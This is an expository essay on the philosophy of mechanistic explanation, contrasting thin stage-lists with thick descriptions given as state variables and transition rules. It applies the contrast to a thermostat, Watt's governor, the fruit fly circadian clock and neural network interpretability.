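# Thick and thin descriptions of mechanisms, and what they explain about complex systems and neural networks

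## What a mechanism is, and what it means to explain by one

A mechanism is a set of parts whose activities are arranged so that together they produce something, such as a heartbeat, a nerve signal or a protein. Biologists and neuroscientists spend much of their time looking for mechanisms, and since the 1990s a group of philosophers of science called the New Mechanists has tried to work out what describing a mechanism explains. A thin description lists the stages of a process in order. A thick description also gives the rule and the rates by which the system moves from each state to the next, so that a reader could derive the course of the process. The question of which kind an explanation needs arises for cells and machines, and also for artificial neural networks, whose inner workings researchers now describe in terms of mechanisms.

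### An example and three definitions

A standard example of a mechanism is the way one nerve cell signals another. When an electrical pulse reaches the end of the first cell, the cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell. This depolarises the second cell, which means that the voltage across its membrane becomes more positive.

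Each of these steps has its own mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes the one that depolarises the first cell's tip. At rest, the inside of a nerve cell sits at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. Protein channels cross the cell's membrane. As depolarisation spreads along the cell, it repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped stretch of the channel protein. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore, hairpin-shaped parts of the protein bend into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow in, and the voltage peaks at roughly +50 millivolts.

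Machamer and colleagues draw their definition from cases like this one. They define mechanisms as entities and activities whose organisation makes them "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". Entities are things such as channels and ions. Activities are what these things do, and verbs such as "bind", "repel", "turn" and "open" usually name them. "Regular" means that the mechanism works in the same way under the same conditions, always or for the most part.

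In *Rethinking Mechanistic Explanation*, Glennan (2002) treats a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts, where "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations" describe the interactions. These generalizations state how a change in one part changes another, and they still hold when someone interferes with the first part. His 1996 definition referred to direct causal laws instead. Machamer and colleagues objected that biology has few such laws. For example, Ohm's law describes some aspects of nerve transmission, but no law describes how proteins bind to stretches of DNA.

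In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Their example is the heart, whose chambers contract and relax while its valves keep blood from flowing backwards, all with precise timing. They object to defining a mechanism as running from start to finish, because they think this keeps attention on linear processes, when a mechanism inside a larger one responds continuously to the conditions around it. This objection bears directly on thin descriptions, which are lists of stages from start to finish.

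An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists these three definitions as the most commonly cited. The current text (2015, revised 2024) reports that many philosophers have since settled on a minimal version, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. This version no longer requires a mechanism to work regularly, because some work only once, or to have a function, because some serve no purpose.

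Every version of the definition includes a phenomenon, parts, activities and organisation. The phenomenon is the behaviour of the whole that someone wants to explain, and it determines what belongs to the mechanism. A component of a nerve cell that makes no difference to the signal is not part of the signalling mechanism, however close it is to the parts that do. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a pile of sand, whose mass is the sum of the masses of its grains however they are arranged, with a mantle clock, which would not work if its parts were swapped around.

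A mechanism is organised in time as well as space. Machamer and colleagues write that activities must have a temporal order, a rate and a duration, so the account included rates from early on. A list of stages records only the order, which by itself is weak evidence of a mechanism. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Tuesday doesn't cause Wednesday, even though Wednesday always follows it.

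### Laws, and models that only fit

For much of the twentieth century, the leading view among philosophers was that scientists explain an event by deriving it from a general law and the conditions at the time. But many such derivations explain nothing. Trigonometry gives the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. A forecaster can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm.

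Bechtel and Abrahamsen give an example from cell biology. In the last phase of respiration, a cell makes at most three molecules of ATP, its energy carrier, for each oxygen it consumes. Even if this is a law, it only describes the limit. A biologist who knows it can predict what the next cell will do but still does not know why. The explanation is the mechanism, in which the main reaction that forms ATP occurs three times along the chain of reactions that ends in water.

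A model that fits the data can fall short in the same way. Philosophers call a model phenomenal when it describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and what modulates the relation between them, but not the causal structure that connects them. The ideal gas law is the standard example, because it relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing the molecules.

Equations that predict well therefore may not explain. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the action potential, the pulse that travels along a nerve cell, lets us derive features of the pulse from laws of physics and chemistry together with background conditions. Hodgkin and Huxley nonetheless insisted that they had not explained the pulse, and Craver defends their view in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* argues that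 the model does explain, because deliberately leaving out molecular specifics allows it to explain the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events. The two papers disagree about whether an explanation at the scale of the cell needs the missing molecular detail.

### How it came about, and how it works now

Mechanists do not deny that laws can help to explain things. Whether they do depends on the question, and a "why" question can have at least two meanings. If someone asks why a balloon expanded, we can answer that someone heated it, which gives the causal history of the event without mentioning molecules. If they ask why a balloon expands when heated, we can answer that the molecules inside gain energy on average and strike the wall with greater collective force, which describes what the behaviour consists in while it happens. Philosophers call the first kind of explanation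 etiological and the second constitutive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the distinction to Wesley Salmon's 1984 work.

Explaining how a capacity develops can be very different from explaining how it works. For example, the growth of the hippocampus and conversations with parents help explain how children become able to recall episodes from their own lives. To explain how people encode an episode, we describe the working parts, what each does and how they fit together, and the conversations with parents are no longer relevant. A good answer to either question can be useless for the other, which is easy to forget with a trained system.

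### Sketches, and descriptions in general

Scientists rarely discover a whole mechanism at once. Machamer and colleagues call a description with acknowledged gaps a mechanism sketch. Some of its stages are black boxes, or an arrow between two stages stands for an activity nobody can yet name. They use the term mechanism schema for a description that also leaves out detail, and may look the same on the page, but whose users know how to fill in the detail when they need it.

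In 1953, for example, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells build proteins. It showed the source of energy and the site of assembly, but it was a sketch with an obvious gap, because it had no step that puts the amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, in the right order. James Watson's 1954 diagram accompanied a proposal that filled this gap. It held that the bases of RNA form holes of different shapes, each amino acid drops into the hole that fits it, and neighbouring amino acids then bond.

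Watson's idea made sense of everything known at the time, but it was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, and this RNA is very similar across species whose DNA differs widely, so its holes could hardly account for such different proteins. The order of the amino acids comes instead from messenger RNA, a copy of the DNA, whose bases pair with those of the small transfer RNAs that deliver the amino acids. Machamer and colleagues grant that a wrong account like this still makes a phenomenon intelligible, because it shows how the phenomenon might come about. If they are right, the feeling of understanding a process is poor evidence of actually understanding it.

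It helps to distinguish a mechanism, such as one in a cell, from what people write and draw about it. In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein attributes many disputes in the field to a failure to separate mechanisms in the world, representations of them (usually models), and explanations, which are answers to why-questions. One long dispute is over whether the mechanism itself explains. Carl Craver has said that the cut brake line explains the car crash and that no sentence about it does; William Bechtel has replied that mechanisms do not explain themselves. Hochstein thinks the two sides differ in little more than terminology, because both distinguish the brake line from the report of it. That seems right, at least for judging descriptions.

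"Thick" and "thin" apply to descriptions of mechanisms, not to the mechanisms themselves. A textbook can describe the sodium channel in four numbered steps, with a set of equations, or both, and the channel works the same way regardless. We therefore can't infer that a system works in separate steps because an account of it has separate steps. Machamer and colleagues warn that their stages are often a convenient way of dividing up a continuous process.

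### Neural networks and mechanistic interpretability

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Programmers write the arithmetic that uses the weights but do not choose the weights by hand. In a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

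Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads. Without these heads, the model would process each position in the text in isolation. For each token, an attention head scores that token and every earlier one, then mixes information from the high-scoring positions into the current position. This is how information from a name near the start of a sentence can reach a pronoun near the end.

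A forward pass is one run from input to output, layer by layer. It produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program selects one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs another pass on the longer text, so a paragraph of output takes a hundred passes or more.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. The program processes a passage of real text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, calculates for every weight which small change would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and developers usually add further rounds that reward the kinds of answer they want. The two kinds of why-question from the memory example apply here too. Training explains how a network became able to add numbers, while the forward pass, with the weights fixed, explains how it adds 36 and 59.

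Anyone who has a neural network's weights can recompute every activation, which no neuroscientist can do for a brain. Yet a printout of billions of multiplications would not help a reader understand why the network gave its answer. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to find better explanations of trained networks in the computations inside them.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name "mechanistic interpretability" to the researcher Chris Olah. It first appeared in public in a series of articles about image classification networks that he and others at the AI company OpenAI began publishing in March 2020. Most interpretability work on such networks then consisted of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output. Olah wanted a name that distinguished his group's work on circuits, which are subsets of a network's components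 that carry out some task. A year later, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code, a comparison that has remained in use.

The term has since spread, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses of it. The narrowest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms between a network's input and output, at the level of its internal representations. A broader use covers any study of a network's internals. The other two are social. "Mechanistic" can mean the work of one community, which grew up around AI safety, or it can mean all interpretability research. A paper with the label may therefore make no causal claim, and in 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the field's research at the time rarely mentioned causality.

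Only the narrowest use has much to do with mechanisms in the philosophers' sense, and it matches that sense only loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe take the word from causal modelling, where a causal mechanism is a function that turns the values of some variables, the causes, into the values of others, the effects. This is close to Glennan's generalisations about change, but further from the view of Machamer and colleagues, who thought that inputs, outputs and changes of state were not enough to describe a mechanism.

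Given the text "ABABA", a language model can use induction heads to predict "B". Some attention heads locate an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it. Some researchers want a stricter standard, on which a mechanistic account must trace the whole causal path from input to output. The induction head account does not meet this standard because it does not explain how the network identifies "ABABA" as a repeating pair, or how attention to an earlier "B" leads to "B" as the output. Machamer and colleagues would call such an incomplete account a sketch.

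## Thick and thin descriptions defined

A mechanism sketch with every gap filled is a complete list of stages. A reader may still be unable to work out from that list how long each stage lasts or whether the next one will begin. The reader needs the rule that only a thick description gives.

A thick description consists of state variables and a transition rule. State variables are quantities whose present values together fix what the system does next, and x stands for all of them at once. For a system that changes continuously, the transition rule f gives the rate of change:

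dx/dt = f(x)

For a system that moves in steps, it gives the next state:

x_next = f(x)

We can derive later states from the state at one moment by solving the equation or applying the rule repeatedly. If chance plays a part, the rule gives a probability for each possible next state, and we can derive the probability of each sequence of states.

A thin description lists coarse stages in order: first A, then B, then C. A stage is coarse if it covers many different states. The list can fork or loop back to its beginning, and it can be entirely accurate. But it gives no rule that leads from one stage to the next, so a reader can learn the order from the list but can't derive it.

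### A thermostat described both ways

Suppose a cabinet for growing seedlings stands in a room, with a heater inside it and a thermostat that controls the heater. A thin description of how this works has four stages:

1. The heater warms the cabinet.
2. The thermostat switches the heater off.
3. The cabinet cools.
4. The thermostat switches the heater on, and the cycle starts again.

For a thick description we need two state variables: the temperature of the cabinet, C, and whether the heater is on. The temperature isn't enough by itself, because a cabinet at 20 degrees could be warming up or cooling down. The temperature of the room, R, matters too, but suppose it stays constant. With temperatures in degrees Celsius and time in minutes, the transition rule has three parts:

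- With the heater on, dC/dt = 0.1 × (R + 30 − C).
- With the heater off, dC/dt = 0.1 × (R − C).
- The heater switches off when C rises to 22, and on when C falls to 18.

The cabinet's temperature approaches 30 degrees above room temperature when the heater is on, and room temperature when the heater is off. Each minute it closes about a tenth of the remaining gap, so it changes more slowly as the gap shrinks.

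Solving either equation gives the time that a change of temperature takes. It is 10 × ln(a/b), where a is the distance from the limit at the start, b is the distance at the end and ln is the natural logarithm. In a 10-degree room, the limit with the heater on is 40 degrees. As the cabinet warms from 18 to 22, its distance from the limit shrinks from 22 degrees to 18, which takes 10 ln(22/18) = 2.0 minutes. With the heater off the limit is 10 degrees, so cooling back to 18 takes 10 ln(12/8) = 4.1 minutes. The same calculation works for any other room, starting with the cabinet at 18 degrees and the heater on:

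| Room | Warming to 22 | Cooling to 18 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | never gets there | never begins | heater stays on, cabinet settles at 20 |
| 0 | 4.1 minutes | 2.0 minutes | repeats every 6.1 minutes |
| 10 | 2.0 minutes | 4.1 minutes | repeats every 6.1 minutes |
| 17 | 1.5 minutes | 16.1 minutes | repeats every 17.6 minutes |
| 20 | 1.3 minutes | never gets there | heater stays off, cabinet settles at 20 |

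In a 20-degree room the cycle stops because the cabinet can't cool to 18, so the thermostat never switches the heater back on. In a −10-degree room it stops because the cabinet can't warm to 22. The heater runs all the time but warms the cabinet only to 20. The cycle runs only in rooms between −8 and 18 degrees.

All of this follows only from the thick description. The four stages are the same in every room, and someone who had only the list of stages would expect the heater to come back on in a 20-degree room.

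Adding durations to the list ("warms for 2.0 minutes, cools for 4.1") makes it more informative about a 10-degree room but wrong about the others, because those durations hold only for that case. Adding conditions works better, since "the thermostat switches the heater on when the cabinet falls to 18 degrees" is true in every room. But to predict whether the cabinet will ever fall to 18 degrees, we need to know what temperature it is approaching. Once we add that temperature and the rate at which the cabinet approaches it, we have the thick description.

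### When a coarse description has a rule of its own

A description can be coarse without being thin. Suppose we sort the detailed states of a system into groups, and let T(x) be the group that contains the state x. The groups have a rule of their own, g, if

T(f(x)) = g(T(x)) for every x.

On the left, we run the system for one step in full detail and then look up the new state's group. On the right, we look up the group first and then apply the coarse rule g to it. If the two results always match, we can follow the groups using g alone, without the details. If two states in the same group lead to different groups, no such rule exists, because it would have to assign two different next groups to the same group.

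A clock that shows only the hour, from 1 to 12, is a simple example. If we group the hours into odd and even, each group always leads to the other, including when 12 gives way to 1, so the current group tells us which comes next. If we instead group them into a first half, 1 to 6, and a second half, 7 to 12, then "first half, second half, first half again" is an accurate list of stages. But knowing the current half doesn't tell us which half the next hour will be in, because hour 3 leads to hour 4, in the same half, while hour 6 leads to hour 7, in the other half.

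The condition also fails for any stage that lasts more than one step and then ends. The last state leads out of the stage and the state before it leads to another state inside, even though both belong to the same group. In a continuous process we can make the steps as short as we like, so no stage that lasts for a while and then ends has an exact rule of this kind. This is why even careful lists of stages tend to be thin.

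There are ways around this, but each has a drawback. We could track how long the clock has been in its current half, but the half and the time elapsed in it together give the hour, so we would be back to the full detail. We could also count thermostat switches instead of minutes, since "on" and "off" always alternate from one switch to the next. But this rule gives no times, and it holds only in rooms between −8 and 18 degrees, since elsewhere the next switch may never come.

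Coarse quantities often do better than coarse stages. Suppose two cabinets are in a 10-degree room with their heaters off, and we record only their average temperature. If both cool with a rate constant of 0.1 per minute, the average obeys the same equation as each cabinet, so we can predict it without knowing the difference between them. If the second has thinner walls and a rate constant of 0.3 per minute, the average alone no longer determines how fast it falls. At an average of 20 degrees, it falls by 1 degree per minute if the first cabinet is at 30 and the second at 10, but by 3 degrees per minute if those temperatures are reversed.

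The temperature of a single cabinet is itself a coarse quantity, since it summarises the motion of a huge number of molecules. The cooling equation works well without including any of them. In practice the condition usually holds only approximately, and how closely it must hold depends on what we want to derive.

### Detail, level and discreteness

A description can be long and detailed and still be thin. Machamer and colleagues reproduce a textbook diagram by Gordon Shepherd of the mechanisms at a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. Its labelled arrows include biosynthesis, transport, storage, recycling, priming and diffusion, and its caption lists abbreviations for the molecules involved. But the arrow labelled "diffusion" does not give the speed of diffusion, and adding twenty more arrows of the same kind would not supply it. A recording of the cabinet's temperature, taken a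 thousand times a second for a year, would also be thin. It would contain far more information than the three-part rule, but we could still only guess the cabinet's temperature on the first day the room was warmer than on any day in the recording.

Machamer and colleagues separate the amount of detail in a description from its scope, the range of cases it covers. The scheme in which DNA makes RNA and RNA makes protein covers nearly all life on Earth. The scheme for some RNA viruses, in which RNA makes protein directly, is just as abstract but covers very few cases. Thickness is independent of both detail and scope. Both schemes are thin, and a biologist could make either one thick by adding the amount of each molecule and the rates at which cells make and destroy it. Whether more detail improves an explanation is a separate dispute.

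Thickness also doesn't depend on how small the parts are. Descriptions of mechanisms usually stop at some lowest level that researchers in a field take for granted, which Machamer and colleagues call bottoming out. Molecular biologists, for example, rarely go below molecules and ions to quantum physics. The description of the four steps by which a sodium channel opens, with their helix and hairpins, is thin even though it is at the level of molecules. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the voltage across a whole stretch of membrane are a thick description at a higher level, regardless of how much they explain.

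Finally, whether a description is thick or thin doesn't depend on whether the process moves in steps or smoothly. The clock rule, "add one, and go from 12 to 1", is discrete, but it is thick because it lets us derive every later hour. "The temperature climbs smoothly and then falls smoothly" describes a continuous change, but it is thin because it gives no rule. Digital computers work in steps, so finding steps in an account of a computer program is no evidence that the account is thin. We have to check whether the account includes the operation that produces each step from the one before.

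### Continuity without gaps

Machamer and colleagues hold that a complete description of a mechanism must show "productive continuity without gaps" from beginning to end. If we draw a mechanism as A→B→C, the arrows represent the continuity, and each arrow must stand for an activity we can name.

A thin description can also meet this demand. For the thermostat, we could write that current heats a coil, the coil warms the air, the warm air bends a metal strip, and the bending strip breaks the circuit. Heat then leaks out through the walls, and the strip straightens and closes the circuit again. Every arrow now has a verb, and each step makes sense given the one before. But we still can't tell from this description that the cycle stops in a 20-degree room, because that depends on how warm the cabinet stays as heat leaks out, which the word "leaks" doesn't specify.

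Machamer and colleagues do allow for rates, durations and the energy an activity needs. A description that specified every activity this fully would come close to being thick. But they judge completeness by whether each step is intelligible in terms the field accepts at the time, and a step can be intelligible to someone who doesn't know how fast it goes.

They would also object that the thick description of the cabinet gives only changes of state and leaves out what the parts do. This is partly right, since the coil and the strip don't appear in the cabinet's equations, which would be the same if hot water warmed the cabinet at the same rate. An account can include a rule for deriving what happens next without naming the activity that makes it happen, or the reverse. Bechtel and Abrahamsen use the term "dynamic mechanistic explanation" for accounts that combine parts and their operations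 with a model of how they change over time.

As Machamer and colleagues warn, we often impose the division into stages on a mechanism. In their sodium channel example, "repels" and "turns" are separately numbered steps, but the turning happens during the repelling.

Where a mechanism begins and ends is also partly a matter of choice. Scientists idealise the starting conditions as a frozen moment, though earlier processes may have produced them. The end is a state that someone has reason to single out, such as equilibrium, rest or a finished product. We began the thermostat's cycle with warming, but could as easily have begun with cooling. These choices do no harm if the question is about the order of activities. But a numbered list doesn't show whether two activities overlap or which is faster, so it is inadequate when the answer depends on either.

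### Other meanings of "thick" and "thin"

Philosophers of science mostly draw this contrast under other names. For example, they distinguish qualitative from quantitative accounts of a mechanism, or ask how dynamical models relate to mechanistic ones. "Thick" and "thin" have no standard meaning in this literature, and authors who use the words usually mean a different contrast.

The most familiar use of "thick description" comes from anthropology. Clifford Geertz borrowed the phrase from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle for accounts of behaviour that include its meaning to the people involved, such as whether a closing eyelid is a twitch or a wink. Such an account can be very rich without containing a transition rule. Van Meegdenburg (2023), in *Process Tracing*, uses the phrase in a similar sense when she advises political scientists that their narratives should be more than thick descriptions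 and should concentrate on whatever pushed the process forward.

In *Mechanisms, Then and Now*, the philosophers Psillos and Ioannidis defend a thin conception of mechanism, on which a mechanism is simply a causal pathway to some effect. They think scientists' use of the word "mechanism" doesn't support the further claims some New Mechanists make about what activities fundamentally are and how they relate to powers. They use "thin" to describe a view of what mechanisms are, and mean that the view makes few metaphysical claims.

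Their main historical example shows that a metaphysically thin account can be dynamically thick. René Descartes explained the motion of the planets by a vortex of invisible matter that carries them around the sun, as an eddy in a river carries bits of straw. He held that the matter nearer the sun moves faster, and that nothing more was needed to explain the rest of the planets' behavior. Isaac Newton refused to invent a hidden cause for gravity and instead gave the law by which it acts. Psillos and Ioannidis side with Newton and draw a parallel between his criticism of Descartes and their own of the New Mechanists. By the definitions above, however, Newton's description is the thick one. His laws let us derive the planets' later positions from their positions and velocities at one moment, whereas Descartes's claim that nearer matter moves faster isn't enough to calculate the length of a year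 on Mars.

Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, applies "thick" to causal verbs. The idea goes back at least to Elizabeth Anscombe. Machamer and colleagues report that she thought "cause" means little until we replace it with a more specific verb, such as "scrape", "push", "burn" or "knock over". These verbs are thick because they convey how one thing affects another. The description of the thermostat with the coil and the bending strip uses many of them, but it is thin by the test of a transition rule.

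A related idea is the gears-level model. *Gears-Level*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, defines it as a model whose variables constrain each other so tightly that it is hard to imagine one being different while the rest stay the same. Many thick descriptions have this property, but so do some models that don't describe change over time, such as the ideal gas law.

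The closest relatives of the distinction are in political science, in a method called process tracing, which studies a single case in depth to find out how a cause led to an outcome. Beach (2020), in *How does it work?*, contrasts a minimalist description of the mechanism, which leaves it as a black box, with a fuller one that divides it into parts. Each part is an entity that does something, and these activities form an unbroken chain from cause to outcome. Beach (2016), in *What are we actually tracing?*, calls the fuller approach a systems understanding and argues that it leads researchers to look for evidence of the process itself. He rejects the alternative of asking what would have happened without the cause, which he thinks yields only hypotheticals or weak comparisons.

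This is a reasonable demand to make of political scientists, but it is again a demand for continuity. In the standard picture, as van Meegdenburg draws it, a trigger leads to part one, part one leads to part two, and so on until the outcome. Each part contains an entity and an activity, but the picture includes no rates or thresholds. So although the systems view has more stages than the minimalist view and labels them better, both are thin.

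In *Building middle-range theories from case studies*, Kaidesoja examines an example from Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen about electoral fraud in Imperial Germany. In the first part of their mechanism, landed elites who want to keep their dominance pressure local officials. In the second, the officials use the powers of their office to interfere in elections. Kaidesoja objects that this omits the beliefs and desires that would explain why the officials gave in. More seriously, he argues that the template suits only linear processes and that Beach and Pedersen give no way to describe feedback. Many of the mechanisms that interest social scientists most are feedback loops. In residential segregation, for example, each family that moves changes the neighbourhood for those who remain.

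He traces the problem to two meanings of "part". A part can be a component, such as a political party, which can belong to many mechanisms and interact with other components. A part can also be a stage, such as party leaders negotiating to form a coalition, and stages only come before or after one another. In the cabinet, the heater and the thermostat are components, while warming and cooling are stages. The feedback is between the components, since the heater changes the temperature, which controls the heater through the thermostat.

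Kaidesoja defines a mechanism by its components and their interactions, and drops the requirement that it run through stages in a linear sequence. This is an improvement because it allows for feedback. But an account can satisfy his definition without giving a transition rule. We could describe the heater and the thermostat as acting on each other and still not know whether the temperature will cycle or settle at 20 degrees, because that depends on the room.

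## When a list of stages does not explain

Two systems can go through the same stages in the same order while only one of them does the thing we want to explain. The argument against relying on a list of stages has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To explain why a phenomenon occurs, we have to show why it occurs rather than not.
2. The same list of stages can be true of a system that shows the phenomenon and of one that doesn't.
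3. So in such cases the list alone doesn't explain why the phenomenon occurs.

The thermostat was a small example, since it had the same four stages in a room where the heater cycled as in one where the heater stayed off.

People often want less than the first premise assumes. If a student asks which protein switches a gene off, a list of stages may contain the whole answer. The argument therefore applies only to questions such as why a rhythm continues or why a speed settles.

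A better objection is that the list isn't true of both systems, because a stage such as "the heater comes on again" never happens in the warm room. But a list with that stage already includes the recurrence we wanted to explain. If the list describes only what each part does under the relevant conditions, it is true in both rooms, and the second premise is still true.

### The governor of a steam engine

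A steam engine that drives several looms slows down when someone connects another loom and speeds up when more steam reaches it. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared two devices that could keep the engine's speed steady. He wanted to show that a mind might work without manipulating symbols, but the comparison is useful whatever we think about minds.

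One device works step by step. It measures the engine's speed, compares it with a target, calculates how far to turn the steam valve, turns the valve and starts again. A different component could carry out each step.

The other is James Watt's centrifugal governor. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

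Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives the standard equation for the arms:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle between an arm and the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, n is a constant relating the engine's speed to the spindle's, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of an arm and r measures friction. The left side is the arm's acceleration. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the inward pull of gravity, and the third is friction, which slows the arm whichever way it moves. So the engine's speed at a given moment affects how the arm's motion is changing but doesn't fix the arm's angle.

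By itself this equation would apply equally to a governor that someone had disconnected from the valve. Weinberger points out that philosophers have concentrated on it and neglected the equation for the engine:

I dω/dt = P₁ − P

P₁ is the turning force (torque) from the steam, P is the opposing torque from the load, and I is the inertia of the turning parts. The arm angle θ controls the valve, so P₁ depends on θ. The engine's speed affects how the angle changes, and the angle affects how the speed changes. The valve closes and the engine responds while the arms are still rising, so there is no point at which measuring ends and adjusting begins.

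We can now ask whether the engine settles down. Suppose the valve makes the steam torque proportional to cos θ, so that it falls as the arms rise. If we work out what happens to small disturbances around a steady speed ω₀, we find that they die away only if

r > 2P/(Iω₀)

Iω₀/P is the time the load would take to stop the engine if someone shut off the steam. If that time is 10 seconds, r must be above 0.2 per second. With less friction than this, the arms overshoot, the valve overcorrects, and the engine's speed swings above and below ω₀ by growing amounts. Oiling the hinges could therefore make a steady engine unsteady, even though the list of stages (the engine speeds up, the arms rise, the valve closes, the engine slows, the arms fall, the valve opens) is the same before and after.

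The step-by-step device has the same problem. Suppose each adjustment changes the engine's speed by c times the current error, in the direction of the target, and the engine starts 10 revolutions per minute too fast. If c is 0.5, the error goes from 10 to 5 to 2.5. If c is 1.5, it goes from 10 to −5 to 2.5, which overshoots but still settles. If c is 2.5, it goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5 and keeps growing. So a list of stages can fail to explain even a machine that works in stages, unless we add the value of c.

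Thinking in stages can also lead people to misdescribe the phenomenon. Weinberger points out that, according to the equations, an engine with a governor settles at a lower speed under a heavier load, although textbooks commonly report that the governor keeps the speed constant. The list of stages also suggests a constant speed, since each departure from the right speed seems to produce its own correction. In the equations, the forces on each arm balance at a steady speed, which requires cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), and the steam torque, which is proportional to cos θ, must equal the load. The steady speed is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the load, so a load that is 10 percent heavier slows the engine by about 5 percent.

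The governor can work only if the engine runs more slowly under a heavier load. A heavier load needs more steam, the valve admits more steam only if the arms hang lower, and the arms hang lower only if the engine runs more slowly. Weinberger concludes that the governor's function is better described as matching the supply of steam to the load.

He uses a bathtub to show that the answer to a causal question can depend on when we look. Water runs into the tub at a fixed rate and out through a drain. If someone widens the drain, more water flows out at first, but this lowers the depth and therefore the pressure, until the outflow again equals the inflow. Widening the drain therefore changes the outflow after one minute but not after ten, when the tub has settled. The sequence "the drain widens, so more water flows out" correctly describes what happens at first, but someone who relied on it to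 predict the long-run outflow would be wrong.

Van Gelder thought that Watt's governor works without dividing its task into subtasks, and that nothing in it represents the engine's speed. Bechtel replied in 1998 that the governor does have parts with distinct functions. The spindle and arms respond to the engine's speed, the linkage carries that response to the valve, and the valve regulates the steam. He also argued that the arm angle represents the speed because it stands in for the speed in controlling the valve. Whether or not he is right about representation, he is right that the parts have distinct functions, even though they all operate at the same time.

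### The clock in a fruit fly

Fruit flies keep a rhythm of about 24 hours even without light or other cues to the time of day. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2012), in *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, tell how biologists came to explain it. Around 1970 Ronald Konopka found mutant flies whose daily cycle was too short, too long or absent, and traced all three defects to one gene, which he named *period*, or *per*. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash showed that the gene's messenger RNA and its protein, PER, both rise and fall daily, with the protein about eight hours behind. They proposed this loop:

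1. The cell copies *per* into messenger RNA.
2. It uses the RNA to make PER.
3. PER enters the nucleus.
4. PER suppresses *per*, so the cell makes less of it.
5. The PER in the nucleus breaks down, *per* becomes active again, and the cycle starts over.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen warn that many processes oscillate at first and then settle, and that we can't tell by rehearsing the steps in our heads whether this loop will do the same. Although it is easy to imagine the loop running forever, the supply and breakdown of PER might come into balance, with the gene partly suppressed all the time.

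Brian Goodwin had already built a model of a similar loop in 1965. It has three state variables: the concentrations of messenger RNA (X), the protein made from it (Y) and a repressor that the protein helps to produce (Z). Goodwin allowed each molecule its own rate of decay, but the algebra is simpler if all three decay at the same rate, b. We can also choose units for Y and Z that remove two other constants. The equations are then

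dX/dt = f(Z) − bX

dY/dt = X − bY

dZ/dt = Y − bZ

where f(Z) = k/(1 + (Z/K)ⁿ) is the rate at which the cell makes messenger RNA. The constant k is the highest possible rate, and K is the amount of repressor that halves it. The number n, called the Hill exponent, determines how sharply production falls as the repressor passes that amount. Roughly speaking, it is the number of repressor molecules that must act together.

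At a steady state nothing changes, so X = bY, Y = bZ and f(Z) = b³Z. As Z increases, f(Z) falls and b³Z rises, so the two sides are equal at exactly one value of Z. The loop therefore has one steady state, and we need to know whether it returns there after a small disturbance.

Let s be the feedback slope, which is how steeply f falls as Z increases, measured at the steady state. Let x, y and z be small departures from the steady state. They obey

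dx/dt = −sz − bx,  dy/dt = x − by,  dz/dt = y − bz

Now look for disturbances that change over time as e^(λt), which shrink if the real part of λ is negative and grow if it is positive. Substituting this into the three equations gives (λ + b)x = −sz, (λ + b)y = x and (λ + b)z = y. Combining them gives

(λ + b)³ = −s

One cube root of −s is a negative number, which gives a disturbance that dies away. The other two are complex numbers with real part s^(1/3)/2, so the corresponding values of λ have real part s^(1/3)/2 − b. This is positive only if s^(1/3) is greater than 2b, which means

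s > 8b³

The 8 makes up for how much a rhythmic disturbance weakens as it travels around the loop. The disturbance can sustain itself only if it returns in time to reinforce itself, which requires each of the three concentrations to lag a sixth of a cycle behind whatever drives it. A concentration that lags this much responds only half as strongly as it would to a very slow change. Together, the three lags reduce the disturbance to an eighth, so the feedback must be eight times as strong as it would need to be without these losses.

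The slope can't be as steep as we like, however. Differentiating f and using f(Z) = b³Z gives

s = nRb³

where R is the fraction of messenger RNA production that the repressor blocks at the steady state. The condition for instability becomes nR > 8. Since R is always less than 1, the Hill exponent must be greater than 8.

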